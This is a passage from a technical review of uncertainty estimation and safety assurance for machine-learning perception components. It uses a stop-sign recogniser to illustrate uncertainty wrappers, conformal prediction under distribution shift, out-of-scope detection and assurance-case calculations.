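Jöckel and colleagues suggest that dependent data may explain the narrow range. They calibrated the wrapper on 2.3 million measurements from only 33 people, and cells from one blood sample tend to be misclassified for the same reasons. If all cells from a person succeeded or failed together, error-free results from 33 people would show only that the error rate is below 13 per cent, at the 99 per cent confidence they used. They think it is nearly impossible to obtain independent measurements without an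 unrealistic number of blood samples. The stop-sign developer can obtain independent data more easily, by using one image of each sign.

### Comparison with conformal prediction

Wrappers and split conformal prediction both work with any model and both use a separate calibration set, but their guarantees differ.

| | Split conformal prediction | Uncertainty wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A set of possible answers | One answer and a bound on its error rate |
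| Developer chooses | The coverage | The confidence level |
| Guarantee averages over | All cases | The cases in one leaf |
| Calibration sets | Holds on average over those the developer might have drawn | Holds for the one drawn, with the stated confidence |
| Effect of a weak model | Larger sets | Higher bounds |

Conformal prediction can reach an average coverage of 99.9 per cent with 999 calibration images and any model, because it can always enlarge its prediction sets. A wrapper cannot make its bound smaller than the evidence allows. To report a bound of 0.1 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, it needs 6,905 cases, and the model must get all of them right. However, the wrapper's bound gives the controller more information about the present situation, because coverage can be high overall and still be poor in fog.

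In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (2023), Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues tested both methods on two tasks, estimating the uncertainty of single outputs and producing prediction sets. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single outputs, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For prediction sets, a combination of the two methods did best at giving larger sets to harder cases and at keeping coverage steady across different conditions.

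This result is plausible because each method provides something the other lacks. A developer could combine them by calculating a separate conformal threshold for each leaf, which guarantees the chosen coverage on average within every leaf. Like the wrapper's own bounds, this guarantee holds only for leaves that the developer fixed before looking at the calibration results.

### When the bound can mislead

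A leaf's bound applies to the average error rate over the mix of cases in the calibration set. In the earlier example, the bound of 13.4 per cent for fog was based on equal numbers of day and night images. The recogniser is wrong on 19 per cent of foggy images at night and 1 per cent by day, so a delivery vehicle that meets nine-tenths of its fog at night would have an error rate of 17.2 per cent in the same leaf. Adding darkness to the tree solves this problem, but every leaf still mixes cases that differ in ways nobody thought to measure.

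The wrapper can also choose the wrong leaf if its sensors are wrong. Suppose it rains in 5 per cent of images, and the recogniser is wrong on 10 per cent of these and 0.1 per cent of the others. If the rain sensor misses one rainy image in five, the error rate among images marked as dry is 0.2 per cent, twice the rate in truly dry weather. The bound remains valid if the developer sorted the calibration images with the same sensor, because the error count then includes the effect of the sensor's mistakes. The bound may be too low if the developer used correct weather records instead.

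Simulation makes it easy to mistakenly give a wrapper information that a real vehicle would lack. Gerber and colleagues recorded the weather and the pedestrian's distance and type directly from the simulator. A real vehicle that has failed to detect a pedestrian has no measurement of that person's distance unless another sensor provides one. The study therefore shows how well a wrapper can work with perfect knowledge of the conditions, which a real car will not have.

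The remaining danger is choosing the tree with the calibration data, which favours lucky results just as choosing a threshold with them does. Suppose a recogniser had an error rate of 0.5 per cent everywhere, and a developer examined 1,000 separate regions with 1,000 calibration cases each. About seven regions would contain no errors by luck. At 99 per cent confidence, each of these would receive a bound of 0.46 per cent, which is below the true error rate, and an algorithm that searches for regions with few errors would find them. Developers can safely remove leaves that contain too few calibration cases, as both Groß and colleagues and the blood-cell study did, as long as they consider only the number of cases and not the errors.

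### Use in industry and work since 2024

There is little public evidence from industry. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project with IAV, a German automotive engineering company, that applied a wrapper to an existing component and trained IAV's staff in workshops. The reported benefits are that developers can find risky situations before release and that a vehicle need not always assume the worst case. The account includes no error rates or sample sizes.

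Later work has mostly extended the method or explored alternatives. Both Groß and colleagues and the blood-cell study left out the scope estimate because all their data came from within the scope. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) proposes calculating one from the statistical distance between incoming images and the training data. The demonstration compares batches of 50 images, so it does not provide estimates for individual images.

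In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) identify important readable conditions through a hazard analysis and connect them in a Bayesian network, a model of how some probabilities depend on others. For a self-parking car, the network uses current observations to calculate the expected performance of object detection and its variance. Unlike a decision tree, the network can include experts' knowledge of how conditions cause failures, but its results then depend on that knowledge being right.

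Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE led all the wrapper studies described above, and the road studies used simulated or artificially altered images. In a stronger test, an independent team would fix the leaves and their bounds in advance, then count the errors in each leaf on newly recorded drives, using only measurements from the vehicle's own sensors.

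## What happens when operation differs from the calibration data?

The guarantees described so far assume that the calibration cases represent the cases the component will meet in use. Suppose a developer calibrated the stop-sign recogniser where fog affects 2 per cent of images, and a customer uses it on a coast where fog affects 20 per cent. The recogniser is still wrong on 10 per cent of foggy images and 0.1 per cent of the others, but its overall error rate rises from 0.298 per cent to

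0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 2.08%.

A single estimate for all images is now too low by a factor of seven. Separate estimates for fog and other weather are as accurate as before, because only the frequency of each has changed. The bounds of an uncertainty wrapper also remain valid under this kind of change, as long as the mix of cases within each leaf stays the same.

### What can change

When the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, statisticians call the change covariate shift. That relation can also change. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) describes a cheap air-quality sensor that engineers calibrated before December and left in service over the winter. Cold weather and ageing altered how its readings related to the true concentration of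 carbon monoxide, although nearly all the readings stayed within their earlier range. Similarly, an ageing camera might raise the recogniser's error rate in fog from 10 to 15 per cent. The estimate for fog would then be wrong, and the weather readings would not reveal the error.

Other inputs, such as French road signs or a new German design, lie outside the application scope, and the calibration data support no bound for them.

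Even with the right mix of inputs, calibration can mislead if cases are dependent on each other. Lawal and colleagues calibrated predictions of the remaining life of simulated jet engines. Split conformal prediction covered 96 per cent of cases from new engines when they set aside whole engines for calibration. Coverage fell to only 90 per cent, and 78 per cent in the worst group, when they instead set aside random measurements from engines that also supplied training data. Measurements are easier to predict when the model has been trained on the same engine, so the calibration errors were too small. A developer who calibrates on images of the same junctions used in training will have the same problem.

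The system's own decisions can also make the cases it acts on differ from the calibration data. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a checker that wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5 per cent of the time. If a controller proposes ten unsafe actions in turn and carries out the first one accepted, the chance that it does something unsafe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent, assuming independent errors. With fifty proposals it is 92 per cent. A vehicle that kept taking new images until the recogniser reported "no sign" with low uncertainty would have the same problem, though less severely if the errors tended to repeat. Wan and colleagues propose that the checker certify a whole set of actions at once, with a limit on the chance that any of them is unsafe.

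### Reweighting the calibration data

If only the mix of inputs has changed, and the developer knows how, the old calibration data are still usable. The developer weights each case by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable such an input is in operation divided by how probable it was in calibration. In the example, a foggy image has a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10 and any other image a weight of 0.80/0.98 = 0.82. The weighted error rate is then 2.08 per cent, which matches the rate in operation.

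*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) applies these weights to conformal scores. The threshold becomes the score at which the calibration cases reach the required share of the total weight, rather than of the number of cases. The total includes the new case's weight. If that weight is so large that the calibration cases cannot reach the required share, the method has to include every possible answer, which amounts to abstaining.

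*KMM-CP* (2026) states the assumptions that the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged and that the calibration distribution includes every kind of input that occurs in operation. The guarantee also requires the exact likelihood ratio. A developer can find this ratio for fog by counting foggy images, but must estimate it for whole photographs, often with a classifier trained to tell calibration inputs from operational ones. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives results for estimated weights and a diagnostic for the covariate-shift assumption. Checking that the relation between inputs and answers has not changed still requires labelled cases from operation.

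Reweighting also reduces precision, because a few cases receive much of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 100,000 calibration images in the fog example, it is about 37,700. Some guarantees are more pessimistic than this measure. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example in which one rare group is about 21 times as common in operation as in calibration, while everything else is about equally common in both. A bound that scales with the largest ratio of operational to calibration frequency in effect divides the size of the whole calibration set by about 21.

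Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. In their soft shift, the operational data covered the same range as the calibration data but in different proportions. On two datasets, the relation between the inputs and the true value could also change. Their hard shift required extrapolation on five datasets, for example from concrete up to 28 days old to older concrete. On the other two, the hard shifts were the sensor's first winter and a new kind of engine fault. The table shows average coverage for four of the methods. Quantile regression here is a conformal method that adapts the width of the interval to the input.

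| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Quantile regression, unweighted | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Quantile regression, weighted | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of the cases it answered |

Under the soft shift, weighting repaired most of the damage. Under the hard shift, the weighted method abstained on 85 per cent of cases on average, and on 98 per cent where the task was extrapolation. Abstaining is right when the calibration data contain no relevant cases, but the method still answered about 3 per cent of the cases with older concrete, and its intervals contained the true strength in only two-thirds of those.

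The method also abstained often under the soft shift when the effective sample size was small, for example on 54 per cent of cases when it was 12. This is unsurprising, since even unweighted conformal prediction needs at least 19 calibration cases for 95 per cent coverage. Exact weights did not reduce abstention. Averaged over six datasets, the method abstained on 28 per cent of cases with exact weights and 26 per cent with estimated ones.

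Weighting cannot detect a changed relation between inputs and answers, because the inputs still resemble the calibration data. On the winter sensor data, the weighted method answered about a third of cases and covered 95 per cent of them, though no theorem guaranteed this. In the run that Lawal and colleagues followed through the winter, the unweighted version's monthly coverage was between 86 and 93 per cent from December to March. Tests on data from before December had not indicated that coverage would be this low.

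### Bounds that loosen as the shift grows

A developer who cannot correct for a shift may still be able to put an upper bound on its effect. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. An error is an event, so if its probability was α in calibration and the distance between the calibration and operating distributions is *d*, its probability in operation is at most α + *d*. As Lawal and colleagues note, Barber and others proved a more general bound of this kind for conformal prediction in 2023.

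In the fog example, *d* is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18, so the bound on the overall error rate is 18.3 per cent, about nine times the true rate of 2.08 per cent. The bound is this loose because it covers the case where the recogniser fails on every additional foggy image.

*C-GRPO* (2026) checked such a bound on a language model calibrated for a target of 88 per cent coverage on school mathematics problems. Coverage stayed well above the bound even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Because the bound is so loose, this is weak evidence that coverage stayed near the target.

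Finding *d* is the larger difficulty. Two samples of photographs will hardly ever share an image, so without further assumptions it is impossible to tell from the samples whether their distributions are identical or completely different. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, assume a limit on how far the features of each class move, measured by the Wasserstein distance. They calibrate on unlabelled images from the new setting, using the classifier's own answers as labels and randomising them where it is uncertain. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. It would help less with a recogniser that confidently overlooks snow-covered signs, because its wrong answers would be used as calibration labels.

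### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that updates the threshold *q* after each case:

new *q* = *q* + η(*e* − α).

Here α is the target miss rate, η is the step size, and *e* is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 1 per cent and a step size of 0.05, each miss raises the threshold by 0.0495 and each success lowers it by 0.0005. If the scores and the first threshold lie between 0 and 1, the number of misses never differs from the target number by more than (1 + η)/η, which is 21 here. After 10,000 cases there will be between 79 and 121 misses, regardless of how the weather changed.

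This guarantee does not limit the chance of missing the next sign. During a long spell of clear weather the threshold drifts down, so the first foggy images get sets that are too small. The resulting misses push the threshold back up, and the average miss rate still meets the target even if all the misses happened in fog. The rule also raises the miss rate when it is below the target, so with a perfect recogniser the threshold would keep falling until about one set in a hundred was empty.

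*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, from King's College London, describes the same idea for a system that chooses its own next trial, so its data depend on its earlier decisions. The method controls the fraction of unsafe trials. This may be acceptable for film recommendations, one of the paper's test cases, but a vehicle needs protection at each junction.

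Gui and colleagues show that controlling the average miss rate very tightly makes individual predictions worse. Suppose an ideal predictor has exactly a 1 per cent chance of missing each answer. By chance alone, its number of misses varies with a standard deviation of about 10 after 10,000 cases and about 100 after a million. The rule above allows the number of misses to differ from the expected number by only 21 even after a million cases, so it must be more cautious than the ideal predictor after unlucky runs and less cautious after lucky ones.

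They then ask how much control is possible without this drawback. Suppose the observed miss rate after *T* cases must stay within a constant times *T*^(−β) of the target, on every possible sequence. For β up to 1/2, an algorithm can meet this requirement and still have coverage errors that add up to order √*T*, as with ordinary split conformal prediction, if the data are independent draws from one distribution. For larger β, this total must grow at least as fast as *T*^β. Their algorithm uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when necessary to stay within the limit.

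All these methods need the true answer after every case. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) instead lets the system choose when to ask for it. A case counts as uncovered whenever the system asks, so asking often lowers the reported coverage.

### Detecting inputs outside the scope

None of the repairs provides a useful bound for inputs unlike any in the calibration data, so a system should try to detect such inputs. SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares recent inputs with the training data. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes the procedure. The developer stores the distribution of each feature for each class. In operation, the system collects a batch of inputs, groups them by predicted class and measures how far their distributions are from the stored ones. If the distance is below a chosen threshold, the system accepts the classifier's predictions.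 If it is well above, an operator may have to take over.

One such measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of training inputs for which a feature is at most *x*, and *G*(*x*) the same share for recent inputs. The distance is

*D* = the largest value of |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| over all *x*.

If 30 per cent of training images but 70 per cent of recent ones are below a certain brightness, *D* is at least 0.4.

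SafeML needs many inputs for a reliable comparison. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) report that two methods of choosing the batch size gave 120 and 140 samples for a synthetic driving dataset. If the vehicle kept one image from each junction, it could pass 140 French junctions before raising an alarm. The distance measures how different the inputs are, which may not match how dangerous the difference is. Autumn leaves change the colours of most images but may do no harm. A redesigned stop sign changes only a small part of a few images, and if the recogniser misses it, SafeML compares those images with the many ordinary ones labelled "no sign", where they have little effect. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes choosing the threshold as a challenge.

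Farhad and colleagues replace the decision to trust or distrust with a number between 0 and 1. They prepare batches with a growing share of out-of-scope images, usually ones they have corrupted with blur or artificial weather. They then fit a curve that predicts a batch's error rate from its distance. In Fraunhofer IESE's demonstration, a model for German traffic signs received values of at most 0.11 on ten batches of traffic signs and at least 0.88 on ten batches of house numbers.

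House numbers are an easy test because they look much less like German signs than French signs do. In a harder demonstration, a person detector trained on everyday photographs received values of about 0.43 to 0.47 on street scenes from another collection. Fraunhofer IESE does not report how often the detector was wrong on those scenes, so the values show that the collections differ but not whether the predicted error rates are right. A curve fitted to blurred images may also give the wrong error rate for sharp images of unfamiliar signs.

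### Why the detection rate is unknown

A developer would need a representative sample of out-of-scope inputs to estimate what share of them a detector catches. Kläs and colleagues, drawing on a 2020 paper by Kläs and Jöckel, argue that no such sample exists. The developer has representative data only from inside the scope. The developer can use those data to measure how often the detector raises a false alarm, and can use collections of unfamiliar images to compare two detectors on those collections. Neither result establishes what share of the out-of-scope inputs in actual use the detector will catch.

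A detector of out-of-scope inputs might catch 99 per cent of house numbers but only 10 per cent of redesigned stop signs. If nine in ten out-of-scope inputs are redesigned signs and the rest are house numbers, it catches about 19 per cent overall. If only one in ten is a redesigned sign, it catches about 90 per cent. Nobody knows the proportions in advance, and many kinds of unfamiliar input will not have been anticipated. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend such detectors as a last line of defence but doubt that a safety calculation should assume any benefit from them.

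They make an exception for known departures that a vehicle can measure directly. A satellite position shows whether the car has left Germany, and data on position errors can support a claim about how reliable this check is. In their example, half of all out-of-scope cases occur abroad and the position check catches 99 per cent of these, or 49.5 per cent of the total. They claim no credit for detecting the other half, which includes new sign designs. The exception is only partial because the assumed share of cases abroad depends on an estimate of how common all the other departures are, which is partly a matter of judgement.

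### Monitoring when true answers are late or missing

After release, a developer should check whether the stated error rates still hold, which requires knowing the correct answers. A driver who takes over after a warning may reveal whether there was a stop sign. But when the recogniser misses a sign without a warning, the error may go unnoticed, so the most dangerous failures are the least likely to be recorded.

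Slow labelling makes the problem worse. If labelling takes three months, the foggy season may be over before the developer learns that the bound for fog was too low. During those months, an online rule would use a threshold based on the previous season.

Low error rates are also hard to monitor with few labels. Suppose the developer labels 1,000 random clear-weather images a month, and the error rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The expected number of errors rises from one to two a month. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent a month, the developer must set the alarm threshold at four errors or more, which the higher rate produces in only about one month in seven.

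Cumulative averages can also hide a problem. If the recogniser fails more often than stated in winter and less often in summer, the total number of errors since release may be close to the expected number. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) shows how monitoring from a single starting point can miss such swings, and uses the largest deviation instead.

Statisticians speak of selective labels when past decisions determine which answers anyone sees. A lender, for example, learns about repayment only from applicants who received a loan. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows why more records of the same kind cannot solve the problem. Suppose the answer is known for a quarter of cases, half of them "yes" and half "no". A model that always predicts "no" and one that always predicts "yes" are each right in half of the known cases. But if every hidden answer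 is "no", the first is right in 87.5 per cent of all cases and the second in 12.5 per cent. The figures are reversed if every hidden answer is "yes".

Mansouri draws conclusions about the hidden cases by assuming a limit, Γ, on the factor by which the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and observed cases that otherwise look the same. Suppose reviewers check a quarter of similar outputs and find that 10 per cent of these are wrong. With Γ = 2, the error rate among the unchecked outputs could be from 5.3 to 18.2 per cent, so the overall rate lies between 6.4 and 16.1 per cent. More data reduces the sampling error around these limits but does not bring them closer together.

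Mansouri derives such ranges for the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5 per cent, and adds a margin for sampling error. If a model's whole range lies below an acceptable limit, Mansouri certifies that the model meets that limit. If the ranges of two models do not overlap, Mansouri certifies which has the lower risk. The certificates hold simultaneously for all the models compared, at a stated confidence level. They require that every kind of case had some chance of being observed, and that the developer can bound the errors of the auxiliary models used in the calculation.

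In a test on loans with known repayments, Mansouri hid about 55 per cent of the outcomes in a way that corresponded to Γ = 3. With that value, the method compared models by their estimated ranges for the worst 5 per cent of losses. It ranked 37 of 60 pairs, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. With Γ = 1, which assumes that hidden outcomes resemble observed ones, it ranked all 120 pairs across two definitions of the worst cases and got 16 wrong. In real use, the right Γ cannot be determined from the records, so it has to come from knowledge of the field or from additional answers. The certificate also applies to a fixed population, so it does not cover changes in conditions such as a foggier winter.

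Recovering some of the hidden outcomes helps most if the developer chooses the most informative ones. When Mansouri recovered about 16 per cent of the hidden outcomes in the loan data, choosing them this way removed a median of 61 per cent of the estimated ambiguity, while choosing at random removed 16 per cent.

Random checks may still be the better choice for the stop-sign recogniser. If nobody reviews outputs without a warning, they have no chance of being observed, and Mansouri's certificate does not apply to them. A developer can estimate their error rate by labelling a random sample of them, without assuming a value for Γ. The sample must be as large as in any other test without failures, and the developer needs a new one whenever conditions may have changed.

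## How does an uncertainty estimate enter a safety argument?

An assurance case for the stop-sign recogniser has to combine test results, warnings and doubts about the scope into one claim about missed signs. Kläs and colleagues show how, using invented figures for illustration. Their target is to show, with 99.99 per cent confidence, that the probability of the recogniser missing a sign without giving a warning is below 0.002. Safety engineers would derive such a target from the target for the whole stopping function, using established methods such as fault trees, which trace a failure back to combinations of causes.

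The other half of their argument, besides the target, is the claim that the developers removed faults as far as was reasonably practicable. Without this claim, a developer with a lenient target could stop work as soon as the test succeeded, even if an easy improvement remained. They give the example of a driver alert for a very small risk, which can have a lenient target because an alert that often fails to appear is still better than none.

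### From a single test to the full calculation

The simplest version assumes perfect labels and no use outside the scope. The tester shows the recogniser 100,000 images of stop signs on public streets in Germany, and the claim succeeds if the recogniser misses fewer than 149. A recogniser that only just met the target would miss 200 on average. The margin of 51 is needed for 99.99 per cent confidence that the recogniser meets the target.

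Now let *f* be the upper bound on the miss rate from the test, and *o* the probability that a demand falls outside the scope. Every such demand counts as a miss, as in the formula for uncertainty wrappers, so the claim requires

*f*(1 − *o*) + *o* ≤ 0.002.

If *o* is 0.0005, *f* can be at most 0.0015, which allows about 106 misses in the test. Kläs and colleagues would estimate *o* from records of where vehicles have driven, recorded images and how often sign designs have changed, with some help from experts. They treat *o* as rising over time, so the argument is valid only for a limited period. If *o* reached 0.001, the recogniser could miss only about 64 signs, and at 0.002 no test result would be good enough.

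Warnings relax the limit. If *d* is a lower bound on the share of misses that trigger a warning, the condition becomes

*f*(1 − *o* − *d*) + *o* ≤ 0.002.

Kläs and colleagues suppose that 85 of 200 misses in the test trigger a warning. The observed share is 42.5 per cent, and its lower bound at 99.99 per cent confidence is about 30 per cent. The permitted *f* then rises to 0.0021. The satellite position check described earlier catches 49.5 per cent of out-of-scope uses, which reduces the final term from 0.0005 to about 0.00025 and raises the permitted *f* to 0.0025.

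Finally, some labels may be wrong. Kläs and colleagues assume a label error rate of 0.001 and cautiously treat every wrong label as hiding a real miss. The maximum miss rate allowed in the test therefore falls by 0.001 at each step. The table gives the permitted bound and the approximate number of misses it allows in 100,000 images.

| The argument includes | Perfect labels | Label errors of 0.001 |
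|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 (149 misses) | 0.0010 (64 misses) |
| Use outside the scope | 0.0015 (106) | 0.0005 (25) |
| Warnings as well | 0.0021 (161) | 0.0011 (76) |
| Border check as well | 0.0025 (192) | 0.0015 (106) |

One wrong label in a thousand weakens the developer's claim about as much as the warnings and the border check together strengthen it. Better labelling may therefore be the cheapest way to strengthen the claim.

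### Does the calculation hold?

The bound on misses and the bound on warnings each hold with 99.99 per cent confidence, so together they justify only 99.98 per cent confidence. Dividing the permitted 0.01 per cent of doubt between them, as is done for the leaves of an uncertainty wrapper, restores 99.99 per cent and lowers the limit of 149 misses by only two or three. The estimates of *o* and of the label errors also need a share of the permitted doubt, and it is much harder to say when an expert's judgement deserves 99.99 per cent confidence.

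The formula also gives slightly too much credit for warnings. It subtracts *fd* but should subtract *fd*(1 − *o*), because only demands within the scope can produce the misses that the test measured. With the figures above, the difference is 0.0000003. It can never matter much, because the claim fails unless *o* is below 0.002.

A larger problem is that the example's own recogniser fails. With 200 misses in 100,000 images, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 0.0026, which exceeds both the permitted 0.0021 and the 0.0025 that the border check allows. Fewer misses would lower this bound but provide less evidence about the warnings. If the recogniser still warned of about 42.5 per cent of its misses, the argument without the border check would succeed with at most about 157 misses, 67 of them with a warning. Without credit for warnings the limit is 106, so the credit helps, but not enough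 to accept 200 misses.

The developer could get a tighter bound by directly counting the misses that came without a warning. In the example there are 115, which gives an upper bound of about 0.0016. Adding 0.00025 for use outside the scope, after the border check, gives a total of less than 0.0019, so the recogniser passes. With the two separate bounds it fails, because their total is just over 0.002. The direct bound is tighter because it includes one allowance for chance instead of two, and the developer no longer needs to split the confidence level. Separate figures are still useful for deciding whether to improve the recogniser or its warnings.

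Label errors are still a problem for both methods. When Kläs and colleagues combine label errors with warnings, they in effect assume that warnings also catch 30 per cent of the hidden misses. But they measured that share only on misses that the labels revealed. The recogniser may also give no warning for a sign so obscured that the annotator overlooked it. If warnings are assumed to catch none of the hidden misses, the permitted rate in the third row of the table falls from 0.0011 to about 0.0007, or from 76 misses to about 41.

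Such label errors are also hard to find. If an annotator labels a sign as "no sign", the image drops out of a test set of images labelled as signs. Suppose 1 per cent of all images show a sign and annotators overlook one sign in a thousand. Then only about one in 99,000 images labelled "no sign" is wrong. To show with 99.99 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher, someone would have to check more than 900,000 of these images and find no error. Kläs and colleagues suggest measuring how often annotators agree, which takes far less work, but two people can overlook the same snow-covered sign. Comparing the labels with a map of known signs would be a more independent check.

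### What failure rate should the vehicle's designers plan with?

A bound of 0.002 is not yet a probability that designers can use in the calculation for the whole vehicle, because the bound may be wrong. The planning value *x* + *y* − *xy*, derived earlier for a claimed bound *y* and a doubt *x*, comes from Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*. For a bound of 0.002 that an assessor believes with 99 per cent confidence, it is

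0.01 + 0.002 − 0.00002 = 0.01198,

or about 0.012, six times the bound. With 99.99 per cent confidence, it is about 0.0021. This explains why Kläs and colleagues need such a high confidence level. Even then, the bound would have to be about 0.0019 for the planning value to meet the target of 0.002.

However, *x* is the assessor's total doubt about the claim, while the 99.99 per cent confidence level comes from a statistical procedure whose assumptions may be false. If the assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the test images do not represent German streets, *x* is at least about 0.01 and the planning value returns to 0.012. Collecting ten times as many images from the same source would not reduce that doubt.

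The formula assumes the worst case, that the system is certain to fail if the claim is wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a less severe alternative, arguing that the claim is wrong by at most a factor of 100. With 1 per cent doubt, the planning value would then be about 0.004 instead of 0.012. They warn that this limit is harder to defend. For the recogniser, a developer might defend it with a small test on newly collected images, since even a few hundred would reveal a miss rate far above 20 per cent.

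Designers who ask experts only for the most likely probability of failure on demand (pfd) will tend to plan with a figure that is too low, because a small probability of a very bad system can dominate the average. Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts to judge the pfd of a safety function from a European nuclear research project, and let them request more information and discuss their answers. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 per cent confident that the pfd was below 0.01, yet the average pfd implied by their beliefs was about 0.01.

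### Why hard images defeat the recogniser and its warnings together

A developer can multiply the probability of a miss by the probability of no warning without assuming that the two are independent, as long as the second probability is measured on actual misses under operational conditions. Measuring it on anything else introduces the assumption of independence.

Suppose snow covers 1 per cent of signs. The recogniser misses 10 per cent of snow-covered signs and 0.1 per cent of the others, so its overall miss rate is about 0.2 per cent and snow accounts for half of its misses. Its warnings catch 70 per cent of misses in ordinary conditions but only 10 per cent in snow. A developer who tested the warnings in summer and applied the 70 per cent to all misses would expect misses without a warning on 0.06 per cent of signs, but the true figure is 0.12 per cent.

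The same difficulty limits the value of a second detector. If two detectors each catch 30 per cent of misses independently, they catch 51 per cent together, and the permitted miss rate rises from 0.0021 to about 0.0031. But suppose half of all misses are impossible to detect, and each detector independently catches 60 per cent of the other half. Each still catches 30 per cent of all misses, but together they catch 84 per cent of the detectable ones, which is only 42 per cent of the total. If both detectors always catch the same misses, the second adds nothing.

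Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, discuss the corresponding problem for two pieces of evidence that support one claim. In their example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, the remaining doubts multiply to 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. They then multiply this by a 90 per cent confidence that the evidence is diverse and independent enough, which leaves 89.5 per cent, less than testing gave by itself. That figure is too low if dependence is the only concern, because the testing would still support the claim even if the two pieces of evidence overlapped. They also give a simpler cautious rule for when the dependence is unknown, which is to claim no more confidence than the stronger piece of evidence gives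 alone.

A developer can often avoid the question of whether two detectors fail independently by running both on the same test images and counting the objects that both miss. This count includes the effect of any dependence between their failures under the tested conditions, but it does not measure how often both would fail in snow if the test set contains no snow.

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) instead build the dependence into a model. Their aircraft uses a neural network to estimate its distance from the runway centreline while taxiing. A Bayesian network combines the camera image, the neural network's estimates and the aircraft's earlier positions into a probability that the aircraft is within two metres of the line. The Bayesian network also includes a monitor for unusual images, and stops treating an image as good evidence of the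 aircraft's position when the monitor flags it. The probability changes as the aircraft taxis, so the aircraft could use it to decide when to stop. But the data for the Bayesian network came from the same simulated airports and weather conditions as the data for the neural network. The samples were different, but conditions missing from the simulator would be missing from both.

### What has to be true of the estimate itself?

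The calculation assumes that the bound on unwarned misses is dependable, so the assurance case has to support that assumption too. Kläs and colleagues require test data to be unused in development, representative of operation and correctly labelled. Other conditions concern the steps between the data and the vehicle's behaviour. The table lists six claims for the stop-sign recogniser.

| Claim | How it could be false | Possible evidence |
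|---|---|---|
| Data: the images are new to the recogniser and represent its use | They show the same junctions as the training images | Records of the place, date and weather of each image |
| Labels: errors are no more common than the argument assumes | Annotators overlook the same obscured signs | Repeated labelling and a comparison with maps |
| Method: the formula suits the way the data arose | The tester counts ten frames of one sign as ten cases | A test plan written in advance, with one image per sign |
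| Implementation: the vehicle runs what the tester tested | A compressed network produces different scores | Tests on the vehicle's own computer |
| Scope: use outside it is no more common than assumed | Germany introduces a new sign | Vehicle records and a fixed date for review |
| Response: a warning leads to a safe action in time | The warning comes too close to the junction | Trials of the complete vehicle |

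The implementation is easy to neglect because the software appears unchanged. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, point out that the vehicle's hardware may calculate with lower precision, or that developers may remove parts of a network so that it runs on a smaller computer. Either change could move some confidence scores across the threshold for a warning while leaving nearly all of the recogniser's answers the same, so a test of accuracy alone might not detect it.

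The calculation should also include the response to a warning, which Kläs and colleagues leave to the surrounding system. If only half of the warnings for missed signs lead to a safe stop, the useful value of *d* falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and the permitted miss rate falls from 0.0021 to about 0.0018. False alarms may lower the share of warnings that lead to a safe stop, since a driver who has seen many of them may react more slowly to the next warning.

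Bloomfield and Rushby would add the claim that the list is complete. In their example, a test process is sound if its way of telling right outputs from wrong ones is sound, its procedure is sound, and the tested software is the software that people will use. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could invalidate the test. Making the developer state and defend completeness gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

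### Resolving doubts before counting them

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby define a defeater as a reason why an argument might fail. Developers must look for defeaters and either answer each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible. They should consider numerical confidence only after they judge the argument sound.

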